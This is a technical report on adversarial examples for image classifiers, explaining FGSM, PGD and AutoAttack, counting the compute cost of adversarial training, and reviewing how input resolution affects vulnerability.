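# The cost of strong adversarial examples and why adversarial training slows as inputs and networks grow

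## Adversarial examples and how networks are trained against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In adversarial training, the best-established defence, the developer attacks a neural network throughout its training and trains it to give the right answer on the altered inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most of the computation goes into the attacks, because the developer has to search for each altered picture.

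The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Goodfellow and colleagues raised or lowered the picture's colour values by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person can't see the change, but it switched the label from GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon".

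Adversarial changes look like random noise, but random noise has very little effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberately chosen changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero. Harmful changes therefore exist close to almost any picture, but they are rare among all the possible small changes, so an attacker has to search for them.

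### What counts as a small change

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 of them (three colours for each pixel), usually on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The length of the list is the input dimension, d. The original list is x, and the list of changes an attack makes to it is δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum allowed size of δ, which researchers mostly measure in one of two ways.

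The ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values may move by up to 8 brightness levels, all at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack limited by the ℓ2 norm can concentrate its changes in a few pixels or spread them thinly over the picture.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 images in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Spreading the ℓ2 budget evenly changes each value by little more than 2 brightness levels. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) applies to images of 224×224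 pixels.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples for an image x that the network correctly classifies as y. The changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if the network's top class for it is not y, the size of δ is at most ε, and every value of x + δ is a legal brightness between 0 and 1.

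Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small budgets by arguing that a camera or file format discards differences below 1/255, so no sensible classifier should respond to them. A budget of 8/255 is too large for that argument, and rests on the looser claim that a person would still give the picture the same label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that this claim fails for roughly one attacked CIFAR-10 image in ten.

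### Training against the worst case

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, θ, the adjustable numbers inside it. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a single number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability for the input x. A forward pass computes the loss by sending x through the layers in order, each transforming the previous layer's output. A backward pass then works back through the layers from the loss to compute the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each weight or input value.

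Training a network changes its weights, while attacking it changes its input. Ordinary training takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. As Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, the two gradients take a similar amount of computation, because each needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network.

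Adversarial training puts the two together. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here S is the set of changes within the budget, D is the distribution that images and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over D. The inner maximisation finds, for each image, the change in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation finds the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

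In code, the formula becomes two nested loops. The outer loop draws a batch of images. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and searches for a damaging δ for each image. The outer loop then updates the weights on the altered images and draws the next batch. The developer can't prepare the altered images once and store them, because each δ is specific to the current weights, which change at every step.

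Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, so this procedure might not lower the worst-case loss. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the ordinary weight gradient, computed at the true inner maximum, gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere, and the search only gets near the maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily in their training runs. The justification still depends on the inner search coming close to the maximum. If the search stops far short, the weights improve against perturbations milder than the worst case.

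### One step or many

Early work on adversarial training was limited largely by the computation needed to find adversarial examples during training. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label. This method got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They also trained a small digit classifier on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples, and its ordinary test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without them. L-BFGS was too slow for this to become a general method.

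Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, and multiplying by ε moves each input value by the full budget. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the best possible attack, because each value would contribute to the loss independently. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses cut that to 17.9%, although the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

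Mądry and colleagues went back to a longer search, projected gradient descent. With K steps it goes by the name PGD-K:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big), \qquad t = 0, \dots, K-1$$

The search starts at x⁰, a random point within the budget around the original image. The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attacker computes a fresh gradient at each new point xᵗ. If a step leaves the allowed region, the projection Π brings it back. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of its value in the original image. With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Mądry and colleagues trained with K = 7 steps, α = 2 brightness levels and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps of the same size.

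Suppose one colour value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and changes the value to either 92 or 108. PGD might start it at 97 and move it to 99, then 101. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, and the gradient for this one may have changed sign, in which case PGD moves it back down towards 92. The extra steps help when the loss surface curves enough within the budget that the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss further away.

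### Strength is not size

A strong attack comes close to the highest loss attainable within the budget. A weak attack searches the same budget with little effort. Neither word says anything about how large ε is, and the two are easy to mix up, because "a stronger attack" sounds like a bigger disturbance. Here is how often Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on PGD-7, gave the right label under different attacks:

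| Attack (ε = 8/255 throughout) | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% |

The top row shows clean accuracy. The other rows show robust accuracy, which means little unless the attack and budget are specified. All the attacks in this table use the same budget, yet robust accuracy differs by about ten points between the one-step and twenty-step attacks.

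Nobody can compute the true maximum loss for a network of useful size, so the evidence for how close PGD gets to it is indirect. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They concluded that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, higher maxima could exist that no run had reached.

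Later work showed that the number of steps is an unreliable measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations, often below what a better-tuned search reaches, so adding steps can achieve very little. The choice of loss also matters. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, goes flat when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any classification, so the network looks robust to PGD even though it is no safer than before.

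### Testing a robust network

A failed attack does not prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget, since the search may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can tighten that bound. The attack used in training is an especially poor choice for testing, because training lowers the loss at the points that attack reaches but may leave adversarial examples elsewhere in the budget. Networks trained with one-step attacks can fail almost completely against PGD.

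Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a demanding standard test of robustness. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that doesn't flatten when the network's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

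They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than ten points. One CIFAR-10 defence scored 89.48% against the cross-entropy attack alone and 0% against the full set of attacks, while Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04% against the full set. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack persists. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network that scores 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

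RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, in case developers start tuning their models to the standard test. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's most robust model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. The robust model therefore misclassifies about 6% of the test images without an attack, and another 18% when an attack changes pixels by at most 8 brightness levels.

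*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates its CIFAR models on only a quarter of the test images, because the search for a single adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes. Testing runs that search once per image. Adversarial training uses a shorter search but repeats it every time an image comes up, and Shafahi and colleagues put the resulting slowdown at 3 to 30 times. This report examines why the search takes so much computation and what that means for training robust networks when the inputs or the networks themselves are large.

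## What one step of adversarial training costs

Each weight update in adversarial training takes several passes through the network, so the compute it requires is the number of passes multiplied by the compute per pass. The number of passes depends mainly on K, the number of attack steps. The compute per pass depends on the size of the network and, for most architectures, the size of the input.

### Counting the passes

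Training on PGD-K takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to the usual rule of thumb from Shafahi and colleagues. The weight update needs one forward and one backward pass, and each attack step adds another pair. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, counts the same way, with two forward and two backward passes per batch for FGSM and eleven of each for PGD-10.

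This rule is approximate because backward passes don't all take the same amount of computation. In a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, the forward pass does one matrix multiplication, Wh. The backward pass starts from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and does two multiplications. Multiplying g by the transpose of W gives the gradient with respect to h, which the backward pass carries to the layer below. Multiplying g by h gives the gradient with respect to W, which the weight update uses. Each takes about as much computation as the forward multiplication. A full backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and an ordinary training step takes about as much as three.

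An attack has no use for the weight gradients. It only needs the chain of multiplications that leads back to the pixels, which costs about one forward pass. An attack step then costs two forward passes instead of three, and the cost of training on PGD-K, relative to ordinary training, is

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

For large K, this ratio is about two-thirds of what the K + 1 rule gives. The rule is exact if the software computes the weight gradients at every attack step and discards them, because each step then takes as much compute as three forward passes.

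Bartoldson and colleagues ran an operation counter on their own training code, which used 10 PGD steps, and got 27 forward passes' worth of computation per update. That is nine times the cost of ordinary training. The formula above gives only 23 forward passes for K = 10, and the other four come from their choice of loss. They used TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to balance clean and robust accuracy:

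$$\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the image x. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far the attack moves the network's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Bartoldson and colleagues set β, the weight on the second term, to 5. The attack searches for the δ that moves the predictions most.

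Their 27 forward passes break down as follows:

- One forward pass on the unaltered image gives the predictions that the attack tries to move away from.
- Ten attack steps cost two forward passes each, or 20.
- The final loss needs a forward pass on the unaltered image and another on the attacked one, or 2.
- The full backward pass runs through both of those, so it costs 4 instead of 2.

Reusing the first set of clean predictions in the final loss would save one pass. For other values of K, the TRADES ratio is (2K + 7)/3.

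| Attack steps, K | K + 1 rule | Plain PGD, (2K + 3)/3 | TRADES, (2K + 7)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 41 | 27.7 | 29.0 |

With one attack step, the search takes 40% of the computation in plain PGD training. With ten steps it takes 87%.

### The arithmetic in one pass

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. In a simple fully connected network, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per input, so a forward pass through N weights takes 2N FLOPs. Ordinary training on D examples takes about 6ND FLOPs.

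Most research on robust image classifiers uses convolutional networks, which do far more arithmetic per weight. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. A larger picture has more positions, so it takes more arithmetic even if the network has no more weights.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets, a family of convolutional classifiers, on 32×32 images and found that the total cost closely followed

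$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

The error never exceeded 1% in more than 9,000 observations across 233 combinations of model and dataset. The constant is about 1,300 times the 6 in the formula for ordinary training of a fully connected network. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine, and the remaining factor of about 145 should be the average number of times a forward pass uses each weight.

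The architecture allows a check on this, though the calculation is not in the paper. A WideResNet has three stages. The first works on a grid of 32×32 positions, the second on 16×16 and the third on 8×8, which makes 1,024, 256 and 64 positions. The number of channels, meaning the values that the network holds at each position, doubles from one stage to the next. Since a layer's weights connect every input channel to every output channel, doubling the channels quadruples the weights. The stages therefore hold weights in the ratio 1:4:16, and the average number of uses per weight is

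$$\frac{1\times1024 + 4\times256 + 16\times64}{1+4+16} = \frac{3072}{21} \approx 146$$

With two FLOPs per use and 27 forward passes per update, this comes to about 7,900 FLOPs per weight per training example, within about 1% of the fitted 7,822. The calculation leaves out the first layer, the final classifier and a few other small parts.

The three products in the numerator all equal 1,024, so each stage does the same amount of arithmetic. The first stage has about 5% of the weights but does a third of the computation because it works at full resolution.

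A single constant fits networks of very different sizes because making a WideResNet wider or deeper adds weights without changing how many times a pass uses each one, so compute grows in proportion to N. N grows roughly linearly with depth and with the square of width. WideResNet-28-4, which has 28 layers and four times the basic number of channels, has 6 million parameters. Tripling its width gives 53 million, close to nine times as many, while increasing its depth from 28 layers to 82 gives 20 million.

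Raising the input resolution leaves the number of weights, N, unchanged but increases how many times each weight is used. If the same WideResNet processed 64×64 images instead of 32×32, every stage would have four times as many positions and every pass would take four times as much computation. For a fixed convolutional design, the computation per pass is therefore roughly proportional to the input dimension d.

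Designers of networks for large photographs avoid part of this computation by shrinking the picture early. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet cropped to 224×224. The ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixels, but ordinary training took only about 2.9 times as long per image. The usual ImageNet version of ResNet-50 reduces the picture to 56×56 positions before its first main stage, whereas versions for CIFAR-10 usually keep all 32×32. The ImageNet version therefore has about 3.1 times as many positions at that stage, which is close to the measured ratio of training times. A network that processed the photographs at full resolution throughout would not have this saving.

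Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, split their input into tokens, which are pieces of words in text or square patches of a picture. Every token goes through the same weights, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token and an attack step takes about 4N. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation in one form of adversarial training for language models.

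Longer inputs also raise the compute per token, because attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, computes a score for every pair of tokens. The compute for these pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, T. In a standard transformer layer with w values per token, a forward pass uses about 24Tw² FLOPs on the weights and about 4T²w on the pairs, so the pairs add a fraction T/(6w) to the FLOPs used on the weights.

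This fraction is small for ordinary photographs. ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, has w = 768 and cuts a 224×224 picture into 196 patches, so the pairs add about 4%. An 896×896 picture has 3,136 patches of the same size, and the pairs add 68%. The larger picture has 16 times as many pixels, but a pass takes about 26 times as much computation.

### A worked bill

The most robust model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained was a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million examples, most of them synthetic images. Their formula makes it possible to build up the bill from a single image:

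- One forward pass on one 32×32 image takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.
- One training example takes 27 times that, or about 2.9 × 10¹² FLOPs.
- All 500 million examples take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

The ten attack steps account for about three-quarters of the total. Ordinary training of the same network on the same examples would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁰.

For comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues use the 6ND formula to estimate the compute needed to train Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama language model. With 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the result is 4 × 10²² FLOPs, only 28 times the compute for this small-image classifier. At the speed they assume for an H100 data-centre GPU (graphics processor), training the classifier on one chip would take about 40 days with adversarial training and between four and five days without. Real runs take longer because GPUs rarely reach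 their top speed.

### Why the steps have to run in order

A developer with many GPUs can split a batch of images among them, because the search for one image's perturbation doesn't depend on the search for another's. If an attack tries several random starting points for each image, those searches can also run in parallel. But the steps within a single search must run in order, because each one computes a gradient at the point the previous step reached. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) contrasts PGD in this respect with its own method, whose extra calculations are independent of one another.

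Goodwin and colleagues cut their CIFAR-10 training time with 7-step PGD from 9.1 hours to 3.0 by splitting each batch across eight GPUs instead of two. The same change cut ordinary training from 1.2 hours to 0.7. Adversarial training gained more because it had more work to divide, but neither came close to running four times as fast. They found that shrinking the batch on each GPU brings diminishing returns. At some point the GPU has too few images to keep it busy, and the time for a step stops falling.

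The layers of a network also have to run in order, so a deeper network needs more sequential steps. In a 94-layer network, one forward and backward pass is a sequence of about 188 layer computations. An update with ten attack steps has eleven such passes in a row, or about 2,070 layer computations. The next update can't start until this one has changed the weights. With the batches of 2,048 that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their larger datasets, training on 500 million examples takes about 244,000 updates and roughly 500 million layer computations in sequence, compared with about 46 million for ordinary training.

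More GPUs can speed up each computation in this chain, up to a point, but cannot reduce how many must run in sequence. Given enough hardware, the weight gradients take no extra time, because the GPUs can compute them alongside the input gradients. The K + 1 rule therefore applies to the shortest possible training time, which grows by a factor of K + 1 even though the arithmetic grows by a factor of only (2K + 3)/3.

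### Memory

A backward pass uses many of the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the GPU has to keep them in memory. They usually take up much more memory than the weights. In the WideResNet-94-16, storing one set of outputs for each convolutional layer takes about 14 million values per image, or 55 megabytes at four bytes each. A batch of 2,048 images would need about 113 gigabytes, spread over several GPUs, compared with 1.5 gigabytes for the weights. Real training code also stores other intermediate results, so actual memory use is higher.

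Extra attack steps add little to memory use. Once the software has computed the gradient for a PGD step, it can discard the intermediate values and reuse the space for the next step. *SORA* lists memory as proportional to batch size for FGSM, PGD-2 and PGD-10 alike. The attack also has to store the perturbation, but that is only one number per input value. An attack step can even use less memory than a weight update, because computing a convolution's weight gradient requires the convolution's inputs, while computing its input gradient does not.

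TRADES needs more memory because its final backward pass runs through two versions of every image. Larger images also need more memory, because the number of intermediate values in a convolutional network grows with the number of positions. If a batch no longer fits, the developer can use more GPUs or smaller batches, or discard some intermediate values and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing them adds up to one forward pass to each backward pass.

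### Measured times

The time an attack takes grows linearly with the number of steps. In *A2*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) timed attacks on a WideResNet-34 with an RTX 3090 GPU. One step took 19.75 seconds, ten took 147.09 and twenty took 287.76. Each additional step took about 14 seconds, on top of a fixed five or six seconds, so twenty steps took less than 15 times as long as one.

Johnson and Rim found the same pattern with a much smaller network on MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The time for an epoch, one pass through the training data, rose from 7.8 seconds with one attack step to 110.5 seconds with 40. Their fitted line is 5.4 + 2.65K seconds for K attack steps, and they attribute the 5.4 seconds to ordinary training. Each attack step therefore takes about half as long as ordinary training, rather than the two-thirds predicted from the pass count.

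The slowdown relative to ordinary training varies more between papers. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that one epoch of ResNet-50 took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD. The table compares several measured slowdowns with the two ways of counting.

| Timing | K | Measured | (2K + 3)/3 | K + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
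| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Goodwin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, two GPUs | 7 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| *Ignition Phase*, ResNet-50 | 20 | 6.4 | 14.3 | 21 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 40 | 20 | 27.7 | 41 |

The first three results fall between the two counts, as expected if the code wastes some work during the attack. (CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.) The last two are lower than either count, probably because an ordinary epoch includes work outside the passes through the network, such as loading and preparing the images, that does not grow with K. In the *Ignition Phase* timings, each attack step adds about 5.2 seconds. Ordinary training should take one and a half times as long as an attack step, or about 8 seconds, but the ordinary epoch took more than 19. If the other 11 seconds went on loading data and similar overheads, the attack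 adds little time relative to the baseline only because the baseline was slow.

Some papers report much larger slowdowns. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a slowdown of close to 100 times. On MNIST, ordinary training took 39.7 seconds and adversarial training with 40-step PGD took 3,933 seconds. Neither way of counting passes gives a ratio near that for K = 40.

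Their breakdown of the time explains most of the difference. Of the 3,933 seconds, 3,723 went on attacks and 210 on updating the weights. The updates alone took 5.3 times as long as all of ordinary training. Since an update takes about as long on altered images as on unaltered ones, the adversarial run probably had about five times as many updates. This fits with Zheng and colleagues' description, which says they compared how long the two kinds of training took to converge. The 99-fold slowdown is then a factor of 5.3 for the longer run multiplied by 18.7 for the attacks.

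Their CIFAR-10 figures split the same way. With 10-step PGD, training time rose from 55 to 2,027 minutes, a factor of 37. The updates account for a factor of 3.9 and the attacks for a factor of 9.5, which is between the 7.7 and 11 that the two counts give for ten steps.

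## How input dimension changes the search for an adversarial example

Larger images require more computation for each pass through a network, but they also tend to make the network easier to fool. This is compatible with the common view that strong attacks take a lot of computation in high dimensions, because fooling a network and attacking it strongly are different tasks. To fool an undefended network, an attacker needs only one point within the perturbation budget that the network gets wrong, and as the input dimension d grows, smaller changes to each pixel are usually enough to reach one. A strong attack has to come close to the worst point in the budget. Whether that gets harder as d grows depends mostly on whether the attacker can compute gradients.

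### Many small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. It then chooses between two classes according to whether the total, called the score, is positive or negative. If an attack changes value i by δᵢ, the score changes by the sum of all the wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

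$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^d w_i\delta_i \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^d |w_i|$$

How fast this sum grows with d depends on the size of the weights. Developers usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the spread of the scores about the same however many inputs there are. If every weight is either +1/√d or −1/√d, the absolute weights add up to √d, and the worst change in the score is ε√d. Here is the result for ε = 8/255:

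| | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Size of each weight | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Worst change in the score | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Typical change from random noise | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the last row, each value moves up or down at random by the same ε, so most of the contributions cancel. The worst change is 55 times the typical random change for the small image and 388 times for the large image.

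If the input values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores would also have a standard deviation of 0.2 at either size. This is only a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. To shift the score by 0.2, an attacker has to change each value of the small image by 0.9 of a brightness level, but each value of the large one by only 0.13.

The advantage disappears if the attacker has a fixed ℓ2 budget. The weight vector has an ℓ2 length of 1 in both cases, so a change of a given ℓ2 length can shift the score by at most that length, whatever d is. The larger image is easier to attack under an ℓ∞ budget because every value can move by ε, so the ℓ2 length of the change can reach ε√d.

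### From one neuron to a whole network

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear model to explain adversarial examples in deep networks, and predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the input dimension d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) points out that this prediction ignores how the weights shrink as d grows. When this is included, vulnerability grows in proportion to √d.

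Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also extended the result to deep networks. For a small enough budget ε, a network's loss is close to linear, and the worst ℓ∞ change raises it by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its d components. They proved that this norm grows as √d in fully connected and convolutional networks with standard random starting weights and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The result holds for almost any layout because a bigger network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but its standard starting weights are smaller by just enough to compensate. The proof does not cover networks with shortcuts that carry values past some layers, such as ResNets and WideResNets, though the same principles apply to them.

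Training changes the weights, so the theorem no longer strictly applies. To test whether the pattern still holds, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d, and the larger images were easier to attack with a budget of about a fifth of a brightness level. Clean accuracy was the same at every size.

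Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on the input dimension d. With a large enough training budget, the dependence nearly vanished, but clean accuracy began to fall at about that point. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then essentially the same at all four image sizes, as if the networks had learned to shrink the images back to 32×32. However, the gradients were still larger on test images than on training images, and this gap grew with √d.

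Copied pixels contain no new information, so this experiment doesn't test whether real detail helps. To test that, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs from 256×256. Ordinary networks were again more vulnerable at higher resolution. With PGD training, however, the full-size photographs gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than the shrunken ones. Shrinking the input is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training when the extra pixels carry useful detail.

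### The same pictures at four resolutions

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026) reports a broader test, which reduced three sets of high-resolution pictures to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400. One set shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed and another shows 30 dishes of food. The third contains images from ten AI generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each one.

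They trained four kinds of network at each resolution: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a vision transformer that OpenAI trained on images with captions. Each had four versions, for a total of 192 trained networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that cleaned the input first, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. The attack was PGD with small steps and an ℓ2 budget too large to limit the search. It ran for up to 5,000 steps and stopped when the label changed, so it roughly measured the smallest distortion needed to change the label.

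Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured distortion by the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the input values. For each network, they recorded the MSE that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64×64 to 400×400, the MSE for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of 15 for the seeds, 6 for the food and 22 for the generators.

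These figures describe the change per pixel value. The total ℓ2 distance is the square root of the MSE multiplied by the number of values, and a 400×400 picture has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one. The total distance therefore falls only if the MSE drops more than 39-fold. Converting the published figures gives:

| Pictures | Change per value, 64×64 | Change per value, 400×400 | Total ℓ2 distance, 64×64 | Total ℓ2 distance, 400×400 |
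|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generators | 2.2 levels | 0.5 levels | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change per value is the square root of the MSE, in brightness levels. The total distance rose with resolution in all three cases, although not at every step. If a network had the gradients that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem describes, it would need the same total distance at every resolution to shift its scores by a given amount, and the most robust networks did somewhat better than that.

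The most robust network was not always of the same kind, so the results for individual networks also matter. On the food pictures, the MSE fell 5-fold to 28-fold and the total distance rose for all sixteen combinations of network and defence. On the generator task, the total distance fell for seven of the sixteen, all MobileNets or ResNet-50s. For the ResNet-50 with adversarial training, it fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Telling generators apart probably depends on faint traces in the pixels, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that higher resolution does the most harm where a task relies on weak cues.

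Averaged over the possible target labels, forcing a particular wrong label required 2.2 to 3.9 times as much MSE as causing any error, or only 1.5 to 2 times the distance. The extra MSE shrank as resolution rose, so an attacker has more control over which mistake a high-resolution network makes.

### The argument from geometry

Some researchers have argued that every classifier is vulnerable in high dimensions, however it is trained. Their argument relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional shapes. On a sphere of radius 1, a hemisphere and all points within 0.05 of it make up 52.5% of the surface in three dimensions, but more than 98% in 3,072 dimensions.

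Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to classifiers in three steps:

- Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to some class. The rest of the sphere then covers at least half.
- Among all regions that cover half of a sphere, a hemisphere gains the least when its border moves outwards by a given distance. Whatever the shape of the region outside the class, at least 98% of the sphere therefore lies within 0.05 of it.
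- Less than 2% of the sphere is then safely inside the class. If the images of that class are spread evenly over the sphere, nearly all of them are misclassified already or have an adversarial example within 0.05.

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere, but a similar result holds there. For an ℓ2 budget ε, the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example is at least

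$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread. (The exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.) The dimension does not appear in the formula. It matters only if ε grows with the picture, as it does when each pixel value may change by a fixed amount. For ℓ∞ budgets, Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee on the cube is much weaker.

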